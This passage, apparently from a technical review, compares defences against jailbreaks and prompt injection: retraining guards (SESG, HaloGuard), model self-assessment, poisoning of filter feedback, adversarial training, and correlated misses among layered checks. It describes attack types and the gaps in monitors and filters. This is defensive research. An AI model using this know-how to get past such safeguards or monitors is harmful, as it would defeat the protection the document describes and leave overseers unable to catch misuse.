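The guard's refusal rate on WildChat rose only slightly. This is encouraging, but the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to that collection. It could refuse harmless traffic from other sources more often.

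### From the benchmark to a real service

Anthropic tried the same method on about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty programme, according to its May 2025 safeguards report. It divided the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier ones, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. Dividing by date makes the test more realistic, because an operator trains on past attacks and faces future ones. But the later participants had not been trying to beat the updated classifier, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who can see that their old methods have stopped working.

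Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days. The update also increased false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic attributed the increase to broader blocking of biology and expected that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce it. An operator who checked only everyday conversations might not notice this increase.

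Peng and colleagues argue that the method can prevent serious misuse only if the operator discovers new jailbreaks early and updates the system quickly. The update also has to work on altered versions of the attacks, because attackers will respond to it, and a single failure must not be catastrophic. Rapid repair is much more useful against someone who needs weeks of help than against someone who needs one answer. It also helps if attackers test a jailbreak on something mild, such as making the model swear, before using it for anything dangerous.

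### A guard that retrains in production

Peng and colleagues start with confirmed jailbreaks, but a real operator first has to find them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a system that covers more of the cycle. The Chinese security company Sangfor uses it to update a commercial guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. Previously, staff collected attacks, labelled examples and retrained the guard by hand, and could handle only three or four new threats a month.

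SESG distinguishes between attacks with a new form and harms with new content. An attack with a new form might be a familiar harmful request written in classical Chinese. Staff find these through customers' reports, their own red teaming, research papers and security forums. A harm with new content is a plainly worded request on a subject the guard never learned about, such as help with gambling. Customers report some of these too, as a bank might if it noticed gambling requests that the guard let through.

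To find new subjects that nobody has reported, SESG compares live conversations with the guard's training data. It converts each conversation x into an embedding φ(x), finds the 10 most similar training examples, and computes

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))),

where x′ runs over those 10 examples. The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and lower for less similar ones, so an unfamiliar conversation gets a higher score. The threshold is the score that only 1% of the training examples exceed when SESG compares each of them with the rest.

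Even if live traffic matched the training data, this threshold would pick out about 10,000 of every million conversations. SESG therefore groups similar ones and sends a group to staff only when it contains at least 30 conversations. Staff decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise.

### Building the training examples

Once staff confirm a threat, SESG uses several language models to write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new form of attack, such as requests in classical Chinese, it derives rules that describe the form and uses them to rewrite existing harmful and harmless requests. The guard is then trained on both kinds in the new form, so it cannot learn to treat the style itself as a sign of danger.

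For a new kind of harm, every harmless example concerns the same subject as the harmful ones. A request for help with gambling might be paired with a request for material that discourages it. Like Corll's matched examples, these pairs keep the guard from learning to block every request on a subject when only some are harmful.

A language model then checks each label, using instructions written for that threat. This should catch mistakes like the harmless request for a warning device. The model also checks the whole batch, for example to confirm that a new form of attack appears across ten categories of harm.

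### Concentrating on the guard's own mistakes

The next step gives more weight to examples that the current guard finds difficult. SESG runs the guard eight times on each example. It counts the example as hard if the guard gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones:

number of easy examples kept = ρ × number of hard examples with the same label.

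The factor ρ is 0.5 for the label that the guard handles better and 0.25 for the other. Without the easy examples, the training set would contain mostly one kind of mistake, and the new guard might overcorrect.

Before the update, for example, the guard blocked 67% of the harmless role-play prompts in the test set, so most of the hard role-play examples were harmless. The published totals imply about 1,104 hard harmless examples and 570 hard harmful ones. SESG kept them all and added about 276 easy harmless examples and 285 easy harmful ones, for a total of 2,235. This lowered the share of harmless examples from about 66% to 62%.

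Ming and colleagues compared this mix with several alternatives for two threats. The guard had missed most of the harmful requests for one threat, gambling, and had made the opposite mistake on the other.

| Training examples | Gambling, F1 | Gambling, false positives | Role-play, F1 | Role-play, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guard before update) | 0.52 | 17.8% | 0.84 | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 0.97 | 2.0% | 0.98 | 1.4% |
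| Hard only | 0.90 | 8.8% | 0.89 | 3.1% |
| Hard and easy, with the two values of ρ swapped | 0.94 | 8.0% | 0.97 | 1.4% |
| Hard and easy, SESG's mix | 0.99 | 1.5% | 0.98 | 1.7% |

Training only on the guard's mistakes clearly did worst. Using all 4,000 examples worked about as well as SESG's exact mix, so the case for that mix is weaker. Its main benefit is a smaller training set, which matters because SESG keeps these examples for every later round.

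### Deciding whether to release the update

SESG tests the retrained guard on the new threat and every threat from previous rounds. It approves the guard for release if its F1 score is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 0.05 on any old one. If the score on the new threat is below 0.90, SESG generates new examples and starts again. Otherwise, it trains the guard further, penalising missed attacks more than false positives. After two failures, staff take over.

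This rule compares each guard only with the version just before it, so a score could fall by 0.04 in every round without stopping a release. Comparing each score with the best earlier one as well would prevent this.

The table shows F1 scores for the six threats that Ming and colleagues studied in detail, in the order SESG dealt with them. The last column is for AdaptiveGuard, another system that updates itself.

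| Threat | Original guard | After its own round | After all six rounds | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| False claims about territorial sovereignty | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| False claims that could cause physical harm | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Role-play | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
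| Mathematical notation | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Most of the test examples come from Sangfor's own customers, which makes them realistic but similar to the examples that started each round. For the three attacks with a new form, Ming and colleagues therefore also recreated attacks from published papers, and the final guard scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on these. One of the six categories is territorial sovereignty, which shows that "harm" here means whatever the operator's policy prohibits, so the same loop could enforce a very different policy equally well.

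From April to June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of the 15 new threats that required an update. Each of the six rounds studied took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These times cover confirming the threat and updating the guard, but not the period when the threat went unnoticed.

The one failure was an attack in a language with little training data. SESG tried twice and then handed it to staff. The language models that write its examples are weak in such languages, so the training examples were poor. Adding more variants would not have solved this, because the same models would have written them. SESG also handles only single requests and exchanges, so it cannot learn from an attack spread over several messages.

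### AdaptiveGuard and HaloGuard

AdaptiveGuard starts an update when a detector flags a prompt as unlike normal traffic. In the tests by Ming and colleagues, the detector never flagged either category of false claims because those requests were worded normally, so AdaptiveGuard learned nothing about them. It did much better on attacks with an unusual form, and on one recreated role-play attack it scored 0.99 to SESG's 0.97. Its updates were sometimes faster too, because it adjusts the current guard with a small set of additional weights instead of retraining the whole guard.

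SESG's developers ran this comparison, but they helped AdaptiveGuard by letting it train on a whole batch of examples where its detector had reacted to only part of the batch. AdaptiveGuard's failure on false claims also follows directly from its detector's reliance on unusual style, which is a poor guide to harms that people ask about in ordinary language.

HaloGuard, from the company Astroware AI, relies on people to find new attacks. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes its weekly competition. For four days, anyone in an open pool of testers can attack an AI agent protected by two guards. One reads the user's prompt, and the other, an exchange classifier, judges the reply together with the prompt. The developers then spend three days selecting successful attacks and retraining the guards.

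Developers first decide which guard should have stopped each attack. If the prompt was recognisably harmful, the attack becomes training data for the input guard. If the prompt looked acceptable but the reply turned harmful, the attack is used to train the exchange classifier instead. Training the input guard on such attacks might teach it to block innocent prompts because of what the model said afterwards.

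For the exchange classifier, the developers mark where the reply becomes harmful and add an example of a safe reply to the same prompt. They had found that an early version's decisions depended mostly on the prompt rather than the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested that version on 332 pairs of replies, each with one safe and one harmful reply to the same prompt. It flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of the pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply, though a classifier that based its decisions on the replies would be expected to do so occasionally by mistake.

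The cause was that nearly every harmful reply in the training data was harmful from the first word. The developers trained the classifier further on about 106,000 replies designed around its mistakes, then averaged the new weights with the old ones. The classifier's average F1 score on six public benchmarks rose from 0.73 to 0.84, and false positives fell by 38%. This result supports using matched examples, though it doesn't show how much the weekly competition contributes.

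### Finding what the filter missed

An operator can also search live traffic for attacks that the filter missed, using a slower or more capable monitor that runs after the reply and so doesn't delay it. If the monitor finds one, reviewers can confirm it and engineers can add it to the filter's training data.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has the protected model, Claude, assess its own conversations. After Claude replies to a user, the system adds a short instruction asking it to report whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives the conversation a priority for human review and explains its assessment in one sentence. Reviewers then have a rough description of the failure as well as the example itself.

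The assessment needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and kept the intermediate results in memory. It only has to process the instruction and generate a few more words. A separate monitor of the same size would have to process the whole conversation itself.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A 1% false-positive rate would be much too high for blocking, but reviewers can use the priority scores to start with the most serious cases.

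The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any misuse that both missed. The method's findings in practice are a better sign of its value. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Investigations by staff can also supply new examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company used what it learned from them to strengthen its safeguards.

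In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that a prompt that gets the model to help may also get it to classify the exchange as harmless. A separate guard may understand less of the conversation, but the prompt has not already worked on it. The published rates don't settle this, because a model could recognise most harmful requests, including those it refused, and still miss many of the jailbreaks that succeeded against it. O'Shei expects operators to use both self-assessment and independent controls, which seems sensible, since the two are likely to make different mistakes.

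### What a delay costs

The number of times people can use a jailbreak before the operator blocks it depends on how long it takes to notice and to repair:

exposure = uses per day × (days to notice + days to repair).

Suppose people use a jailbreak 50 times a day and the operator takes three days to notice it. A repair that takes one day allows 50 × (3 + 1) = 200 uses in total, and one that takes ten days allows 50 × (3 + 10) = 650. Anthropic's safeguards report gives a range of one to ten days for many repairs that only adjust its classifiers. More fundamental changes may take weeks or months.

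Once repairs are fast, noticing attacks sooner matters more than speeding up repairs further. With SESG's 16-hour update, exposure in this example would be about 183 uses, 150 of them before anyone notices. Halving the update time would prevent about 17 uses, whereas noticing one day earlier would prevent 50.

Delaying a repair does more harm when a jailbreak is spreading. If people use it 50 times on the first day and daily use grows by 20% a day, the total is about 270 uses after four days and 2,400 after thirteen. A thirteen-day repair then allows about nine times as many uses as a four-day repair, compared with about three times as many when daily use stays constant.

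The harm a jailbreak does before it is fixed depends on how much each use helps the attacker. Anthropic assumes in its report that someone who wants to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Closing a jailbreak after four days would interrupt such a project, but four days could be enough for a crime that needs only one answer. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each worked for four days, new ones could appear no more often than every 20 to 40 days to stay within that limit.

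### Poisoned feedback

A filter that learns from its traffic also gives attackers a way to influence it. An attacker may try to get harmful examples into the harmless training data, so that the next filter accepts them. Someone who wants to disrupt the service could instead get harmless requests labelled as attacks. Small amounts of bad data can be enough. Shire and Kim showed that ten planted prompts could make an activation probe almost useless.

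Dasgupta and Gupta recognised this danger and added a statistical check before each update. It compares recent inputs with all previous inputs using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the gap exceeds 1.22/√n for n inputs, or about 0.039 for 1,000, the system discards the recent inputs.

This test can detect unusual inputs when they make up a large share of a batch, but not when they are rare. If 1% of the inputs come from an attacker, they can change the cumulative distribution by at most 0.01, well below the cut-off. Natural variation can also exceed the cut-off, so the test would discard roughly one batch in ten even if every input were genuine.

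SESG relies on people instead. Anyone could send 30 similar messages and create a group that reaches the staff, but it doesn't affect the guard unless the staff confirm it as a threat. Ming and colleagues say they keep this human check partly because it makes the loop harder to poison. SESG also uses confirmed messages mainly as templates for its own examples, so an attacker who slips one misleading message past the staff has less influence than in a system that trains directly on its traffic.

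HaloGuard's open competition needs protection too, since its participants supply the training data. The developers select the attacks by hand, remove near-duplicates and disallow attempts to fool the judge. For attacks on agents, they plant secrets in the agent's environment and count a success only if the exact secret appears in the output, so clever wording cannot make a failed attack pass. This check works only for attacks that try to extract something specific, so language models still have to judge whether other replies are harmful.

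### Forgetting old attacks

Training a filter on new attacks can make it worse at recognising old ones, because the same weights handle both. SESG avoids this by starting each round from the original base model and training it on the examples kept from all rounds so far. In the results above, no threat's F1 score fell by more than 0.01 between its own round and the last one. Scores on five of six general safety benchmarks stayed level or improved, and the sixth fell by 0.002. The operator can also discard a bad update without carrying its effects into the next one.

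Retraining a guard with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch is practical, taking about six hours on eight data-centre graphics cards, but a larger guard would need much more computation. Averaging the old and new weights, as HaloGuard does, takes less computation and helps preserve earlier abilities, but it loses some of what the guard has just learned. In one experiment, Lenin and colleagues found that the newly trained exchange classifier caught 73% of replies that turned harmful partway through, compared with 48% after averaging. However, averaging raised its average F1 score on the general benchmarks from 0.76 to 0.81.

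A guard can improve against known attacks while getting worse against new ones. In SESG's fifth round, additional training raised the guard's scores for all five threats it had already encountered, but its score for mathematical notation, which it had not yet encountered, fell from 0.73 to 0.69. The release rule would not have detected this drop because it tests only the new threat and those from earlier rounds. An operator could check for such drops by keeping one family of known attacks out of training and testing every new version of the guard against it.

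## When is a filter a better choice than adversarial training?

A filter is usually the better choice for a defender who has no access to the model's weights, needs a repair within days, or handles too little traffic to justify a retraining run. A developer who holds the weights can also use the testers' findings for adversarial training, which gives the model some resistance even when an attacker gets past the filter or obtains a copy of the weights. But retraining costs more at the start, often makes the model perform worse on ordinary inputs, and takes longer to update than a filter.

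### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a model's average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model is about an input x whose correct label is y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added an attacker to this problem:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over the data. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that shift each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker chooses the change δ that maximizes the loss, and the developer chooses the weights that minimize this worst-case loss.

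In practice, the training program alternates between the two:

1. It attacks a batch of images by following the gradient for k steps. After each step, it brings any pixel that has moved further than S allows back to the limit.
2. It calculates how the loss on the altered images depends on the weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

With a limit of 8 levels and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach at most 108, after four steps. The program has to generate new attacks for each batch because every change to the weights changes which attacks work.

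Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as the weight update. A training step with k attack steps therefore takes roughly k + 1 times as much work as an ordinary one. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, measured training times on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and adversarial training with seven attack steps took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long, slightly less than the predicted eight.

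A faster form of adversarial training avoids most of this extra computation. It uses each backward pass to update both the image and the model's weights. It trains on each batch several times in a row, so that the attack builds up, and goes through the whole dataset correspondingly fewer times. With eight repeats per batch, training took 785 minutes. The resulting model classified about 46% of images correctly under a strong attack, the same as with the slower method.

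Much of the effort in adversarially training a language model goes into finding prompts that work as attacks. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) builds on latent adversarial training, which simulates a successful jailbreak in the model's internal activations and so needs no attack prompt.

Under this formula, training would succeed if the worst-case loss were close to zero, because no change in S would then fool the model. But the program only approximates the worst case, because it follows gradients and could miss a more damaging change. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. This makes a much stronger gradient attack unlikely, though it does not rule one out. The worst-case loss did not get close to zero for their CIFAR-10 model, which was right on only 46% of images under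 their strongest attack.

### The cost in accuracy

In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, standard adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 95.0% to 87.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 59.9%.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) checked whether later models avoid this loss, using 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from a public leaderboard. Papers on robust models seldom report how well the same network does with ordinary training, so Bunzel looked up those figures separately. Where figures existed for exactly the same network, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These figures are for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Some robust models had extra training data, which may hide part of the loss.

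The best models have improved a great deal since 2017. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the list correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of images altered by a standard set of attacks. It is still 5.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary classifier.

Language models may lose less performance from adversarial training. Google applied adversarial fine-tuning to Gemini 2.5, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the Flash version matched other top models on a public leaderboard at launch. However, there was no otherwise identical Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training to compare it with, so the leaderboard can't show how much the training reduced performance.

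### Attacks that the training left out

Adversarial training prepares a model for an assumed set of attacks, but real attackers can use others. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) calls such training "inherently limited" for this reason. In text, even attacks close to the training data can succeed. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversarially trained language models still comply with harmful requests reworded in the past tense or translated into another language.

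Google's results show how uneven the benefit of adversarial training can be. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples that included prompt injections misusing an email tool but none misusing a calendar. One automated attack, which rewrites its injections in natural language, succeeded against Gemini 2.0 almost every time with either tool. Against Gemini 2.5, its success rate fell to 54% with the email tool but only to 95% with the calendar. Another attack, which adds strings of random-looking tokens, succeeded with the calendar 99% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and never against Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model, so the training may not account for all of these changes.

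Partial protection can still be valuable. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested adversarial training on classifiers that detect network intrusions. The average attack success rate fell from 56% to 25%, though the drop varied by attack. The retrained classifiers had a third label, "adversarial", in addition to "normal" and "attack", so the training in effect built a detector into the classifier.

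Filters, like adversarially trained models, have difficulty with unfamiliar attacks. *AMRM-Pure*, a 2026 study of purifiers, reports that a CIFAR-100 classifier protected by the diffusion purifier DiffPure had only 13.5% accuracy under an attack that limits the sum of all pixel changes. The advantage of a filter here is that the operator can update it sooner than they could retrain the model.

### The two defences compared

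| | Input filter | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost | Anything from writing a rule to training a guard | A training run on the protected model, at up to k + 1 times the usual cost |
| Cost per query | Every query adds to the bill | Usually nothing |
| Response to a new attack | Often hours or days | A new training run, followed by tests and release |
| Harm to ordinary use | Blocks or alters some harmless inputs | Can make any answer worse |
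| Access to the weights | Not needed | Essential |
| Undoing a change | Remove the rule or restore the old filter | Restore the old model, along with its other faults |
| Attacker reaches the model directly | No protection | Some protection remains |

The harm a filter does to ordinary use is easier to notice than the harm done by adversarial training. A user whose request is blocked can rephrase it or complain. When a retrained classifier mislabels an image, the label looks like any other result, so the operator may learn about the problem only by testing for it.

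Adversarial training is the stronger option for models that run on customers' own devices or that anyone can download, because an attacker can leave out the filter. However, someone who has the weights can also calculate attacks against the model or retrain it to remove its defences.

### A direct comparison on computer code

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) tested filters and retraining on the same task. Its main model, code2vec, reads a piece of Java code and predicts a suitable name for it, such as "sort". An attacker can change the prediction by renaming a variable or adding an unused one, neither of which affects what the program does.

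The outlier filter looks for a variable name that does not fit the surrounding code and masks it before the code reaches the frozen model. The table compares the filter with other defences against an attacker who would accept any wrong prediction.

| Defence | Retraining | F1 on ordinary code | Withstood renaming | Withstood an added variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1.00 | 6% | 23% |
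| Outlier filter | No | 0.98 | 74% | 97% |
| Masking every variable name | No | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 0.95 | 69% | 99% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Yes | 0.85 | 14% | 31% |
| Training without variable names | Yes | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |

The filter did about as well as adversarial training and reduced accuracy less, but the test slightly favours the filter. Yefet and colleagues used only code that the original model had labelled correctly, which is why that model's F1 score is 1.00. A retrained model may correctly label some examples that the original got wrong, but these don't count towards its score here.

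Adversarial training was also more consistent. When the attacker renamed a variable to cause one of ten wrong target predictions, the filter did better on six and adversarial training on four, but the filter's worst result was 60%, compared with 78% for adversarial training. When the attacker added a variable instead, adversarial training did better on all ten.

At the threshold the researchers chose, the filter withstood about three-quarters of renaming attacks and lowered F1 by 2%. An operator could adjust this trade-off more easily than with retraining, because changing the threshold requires no training.

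### A defence in 14 minutes

*Rapid Plug-in Defenders* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method meant to protect an image classifier quickly after an attack, using only a few attacked images. The method places a transformer, a type of neural network, in front of the frozen classifier and adds the transformer's output to the image, which ideally cancels the attack. The transformer has already been trained for another purpose, so the method adjusts only 36,864 of its parameters. For CIFAR-10, the adjustment took ten attacked images and 14 minutes on one graphics card.

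A transformer originally trained on text raised accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 44% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94% to 69%. One originally trained on images kept accuracy on clean images higher, at 83%, but reached only 30% on attacked images. The method worked much better on MNIST digits, where the text transformer reached 93% accuracy under attack and lost less than one point on clean images.

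The 44% is close to the 46% that Shafahi and colleagues obtained with 5,418 minutes of adversarial training, on the same image collection and with the same limit on pixel changes, but the tests were not equally hard. Shafahi and colleagues attacked the retrained model itself, whereas the main tests of the plug-in used attacks on the classifier without its defender. Wu and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained model alongside theirs, so their results don't show that the plug-in is an adequate substitute.

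A small trial of the test-and-filter loop ran for two rounds of attack and repair. After the first round, the system was right on 55% of attacked images and 74% of clean ones. After the second, in which the attacker had access to the defender, the figures were 65% and 79%. This is encouraging for rapid repair, but two rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would continue.

A loss of 15 to 25 points of accuracy on clean images is larger than the loss adversarial training typically causes on CIFAR-10. A plug-in purifier alters every input it receives, so it can harm ordinary use as much as retraining does. It makes most sense as an emergency measure while the operator prepares a better defence.

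### Training the model on red-team findings

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presents RETA, a two-stage method that uses the findings of automated red teaming to train the protected model rather than a filter. RETA is for agents that read emails, web pages and other outside material.

In RETA's first stage, an attacking model writes prompt injections against a frozen copy of the agent. As in *PIPETTE*, the attacker earns more for strategies that its dictionary does not already cover. RETA saves every injection that works. In the second stage, the agent trains on the saved injections and earns rewards for not doing the attacker's task, completing the user's task, and explaining why its next action follows from the user's request. For example, an agent asked to summarise the recipe page should notice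 that the hidden line about a limerick is not part of the user's request.

Variety in the training attacks made a large difference. When the model was trained only on a fixed set of attacks, new fixed attacks succeeded 26% of the time and one strong adaptive attack succeeded 50% of the time. Adding the red-team findings cut those rates to 4% and 18%, and adding the reward for explanations and the rest of the method brought them to 3% and 8%. In an earlier trial with a narrower automated attacker, adversarial training raised the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks from 26% to 31%.

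He et al. compared RETA with two filters, PromptGuard and PIGuard, and with MetaSecAlign, a defence that also changes the model's weights. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The times are for tasks without an attack.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | User's task completed under fixed attack | Time per task, relative to no defence |
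|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 32% | 45% | 1 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10% | 28% | 26% | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3% | 34% | 34% | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| MetaSecAlign (training) | 4% | 13% | 59% | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| RETA (training) | 3% | 3% | 59% | 2.1 to 2.7 |

Both filters lowered the success rate of fixed attacks but also stopped the agent from finishing many of its tasks, probably because blocking a document also removes the information the user needed from it. An adversarially trained agent has an advantage over a blocking filter because it can read the document and ignore the injected instruction, though a purifier that removed only the injected sentence could have the same advantage.

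The last column shows that a trained-in defence can still add running time. RETA more than doubled the time per task because the agent writes out its reasoning before each action, while MetaSecAlign added no time. The filters added 14% to 37%.

The comparison is less fair to filters than it looks, because RETA learned from thousands of fresh attacks while the researchers used both filters as supplied. A test-and-filter defence would have trained the filters on the same attacks, and nobody has yet run that comparison. The adaptive tests also covered only 40 cases, each with six kinds of attack. On Qwen3-4B, 7 attacks succeeded against RETA and 30 against MetaSecAlign, which is enough to show a difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the other model tested, the counts were 9 and 12, which are too close to show one.

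### Is filtering really cheaper?

Filtering spreads its cost over every query, while retraining concentrates it in one run, so the answer depends on traffic. A worked example shows how. The prices and speeds below are assumptions, chosen to be easy to replace:

- A language-model service receives 1 million queries a day, each 1,000 tokens long.
- A guard with 4 billion parameters reads every query, which takes about 8 trillion operations.
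- A graphics card performs 100 trillion useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour.
- The operator retrains the guard every month, using 48 card-hours each time, as in SESG.
- Ordinary fine-tuning of the protected model takes 2,000 card-hours. Ten attack steps multiply this by 11.

The filter uses 0.08 seconds of computing per query, which costs about $44 per million queries. At about a million queries a day, that is $16,200 a year, plus about $1,200 for the monthly updates. One adversarial training run takes 22,000 card-hours and costs $44,000. Filtering costs about $17,400 in the first year, less than half as much.

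The two cost the same at about 2.6 million queries a day. Other changes to the assumptions can also reverse the answer:

| Situation | Filter, per year | Retraining, per year | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $17,400 | $44,000 | Filter |
| 5 million queries a day | $82,300 | $44,000 | Retraining |
| 5 million queries a day, model retrained four times a year | $82,300 | $176,000 | Filter |
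| Training method that only doubles the ordinary cost | $17,400 | $8,000 | Retraining |
| Each wrongly blocked query costs the operator 10 cents | $53,900 | $44,000 | Retraining |

The last row assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which means about 365,000 wrongly blocked queries a year. At 10 cents each, they cost $36,500, twice as much as running the guard. But if the retrained model gave a useless answer to just one more harmless query in every 1,000, those errors would cost the same amount and the filter would be cheaper again. Small differences in quality can therefore matter more than computing costs, so an operator should measure them before comparing hardware bills.

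The cost of filtering also depends on the type of filter. An activation probe needs roughly 1/21,000 of the guard's computation, so running it for a year would cost less than a dollar in this example. A developer who can read the model's activations will almost never save on computing by retraining instead. A cascade also reduces the cost.

For small image classifiers, retraining is much more competitive. The 5,418-minute run by Shafahi and colleagues would cost about $180 at $2 an hour. Feature squeezing with two squeezers runs the classifier two extra times on each image, so if classifying a million images costs $1, it adds $2 per million. At a million images a day, that is $730 a year, four times the cost of the training run. Over a year, the costs are equal at about 250,000 images a day, or only 36,000 with the faster training method. A diffusion purifier, which may run a large network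 hundreds of times per image, would cost more than retraining at a far lower volume.

### Using both

A developer with access to the weights can use both a filter and adversarial training. Google tested a combination of defences on its calendar scenario, adding a warning at the end of the prompt that told the model not to reveal private information. The test used the automated attack that had been most successful against Gemini 2.5.

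| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, with adversarial training | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The combination had the lowest attack success rate, but most of the improvement came from the warning. The remaining gap between 10.8% and 6.2% may also be partly due to other differences between the two models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* points out that the warning could get in the way when a user wants to share private information. The experiment supports adding an external defence to adversarial training, but it does not measure how much a filter would add, because the warning is not a filter.

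The stronger argument for using both a filter and adversarial training is that they work at different speeds and in different places. When testers find a new attack, the operator can update the filter first and save the confirmed examples for the next scheduled training run. This avoids a separate run after every discovery, and the retrained model will have some protection if a later version of the attack gets past the filter. Once tests show that the model withstands the attack without the filter, the operator can try raising the filter's threshold or removing a rule, so that it blocks fewer of the harmless requests caught by the emergency update.

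## Does adding layers multiply the protection?

Adding a second layer multiplies the protection only if the two layers fail independently. A layer is any component that can stop an attack: an input filter, the model's own training to refuse, or a filter on the reply. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second layer stops no additional ones and 10% still get through. In tests, similar filters have missed many of the same attacks, and an attack designed for a layered system succeeded far more often than standard attacks.

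### The joint-miss formula

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that the two layers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the product of the two miss rates, and the second corrects for overlap in what the layers miss. When each layer misses 10% of attacks, the share that passes both is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, which is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 10% when ρ is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer stops 45% of the attacks that passed the first, compared with 90% when ρ is 0. If one layer tends to catch what the other misses, ρ is negative and fewer than 1% of attacks pass both.

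When two layers differ in strength, the correlation between their misses, ρ, cannot reach 1. If one misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 50%, at most 10% can get past both, which corresponds to ρ = 0.33. At that maximum the weaker layer adds no protection, even though the correlation looks modest.

Engineers knew from machinery with backup components that reliability depends on how often the parts fail together. *Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies this reasoning to security, where the common cause of failure is an attacker who can look for weaknesses that the layers share.

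### Which layers fail together

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a company's database in a single step, so operators often check each action before the agent carries it out. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested such checks on 560 actions that should be blocked. One check consisted of 174 regular expressions, and four others were language models acting as judges.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But two judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, almost five times the 1.1% expected under independence. By the joint-miss formula, the correlation between the judges' misses was about 0.43.

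Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g,

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 instead of 2. All four judges together were worth between 1.6 and 1.8 independent layers. Choosing judges from different companies helped little.

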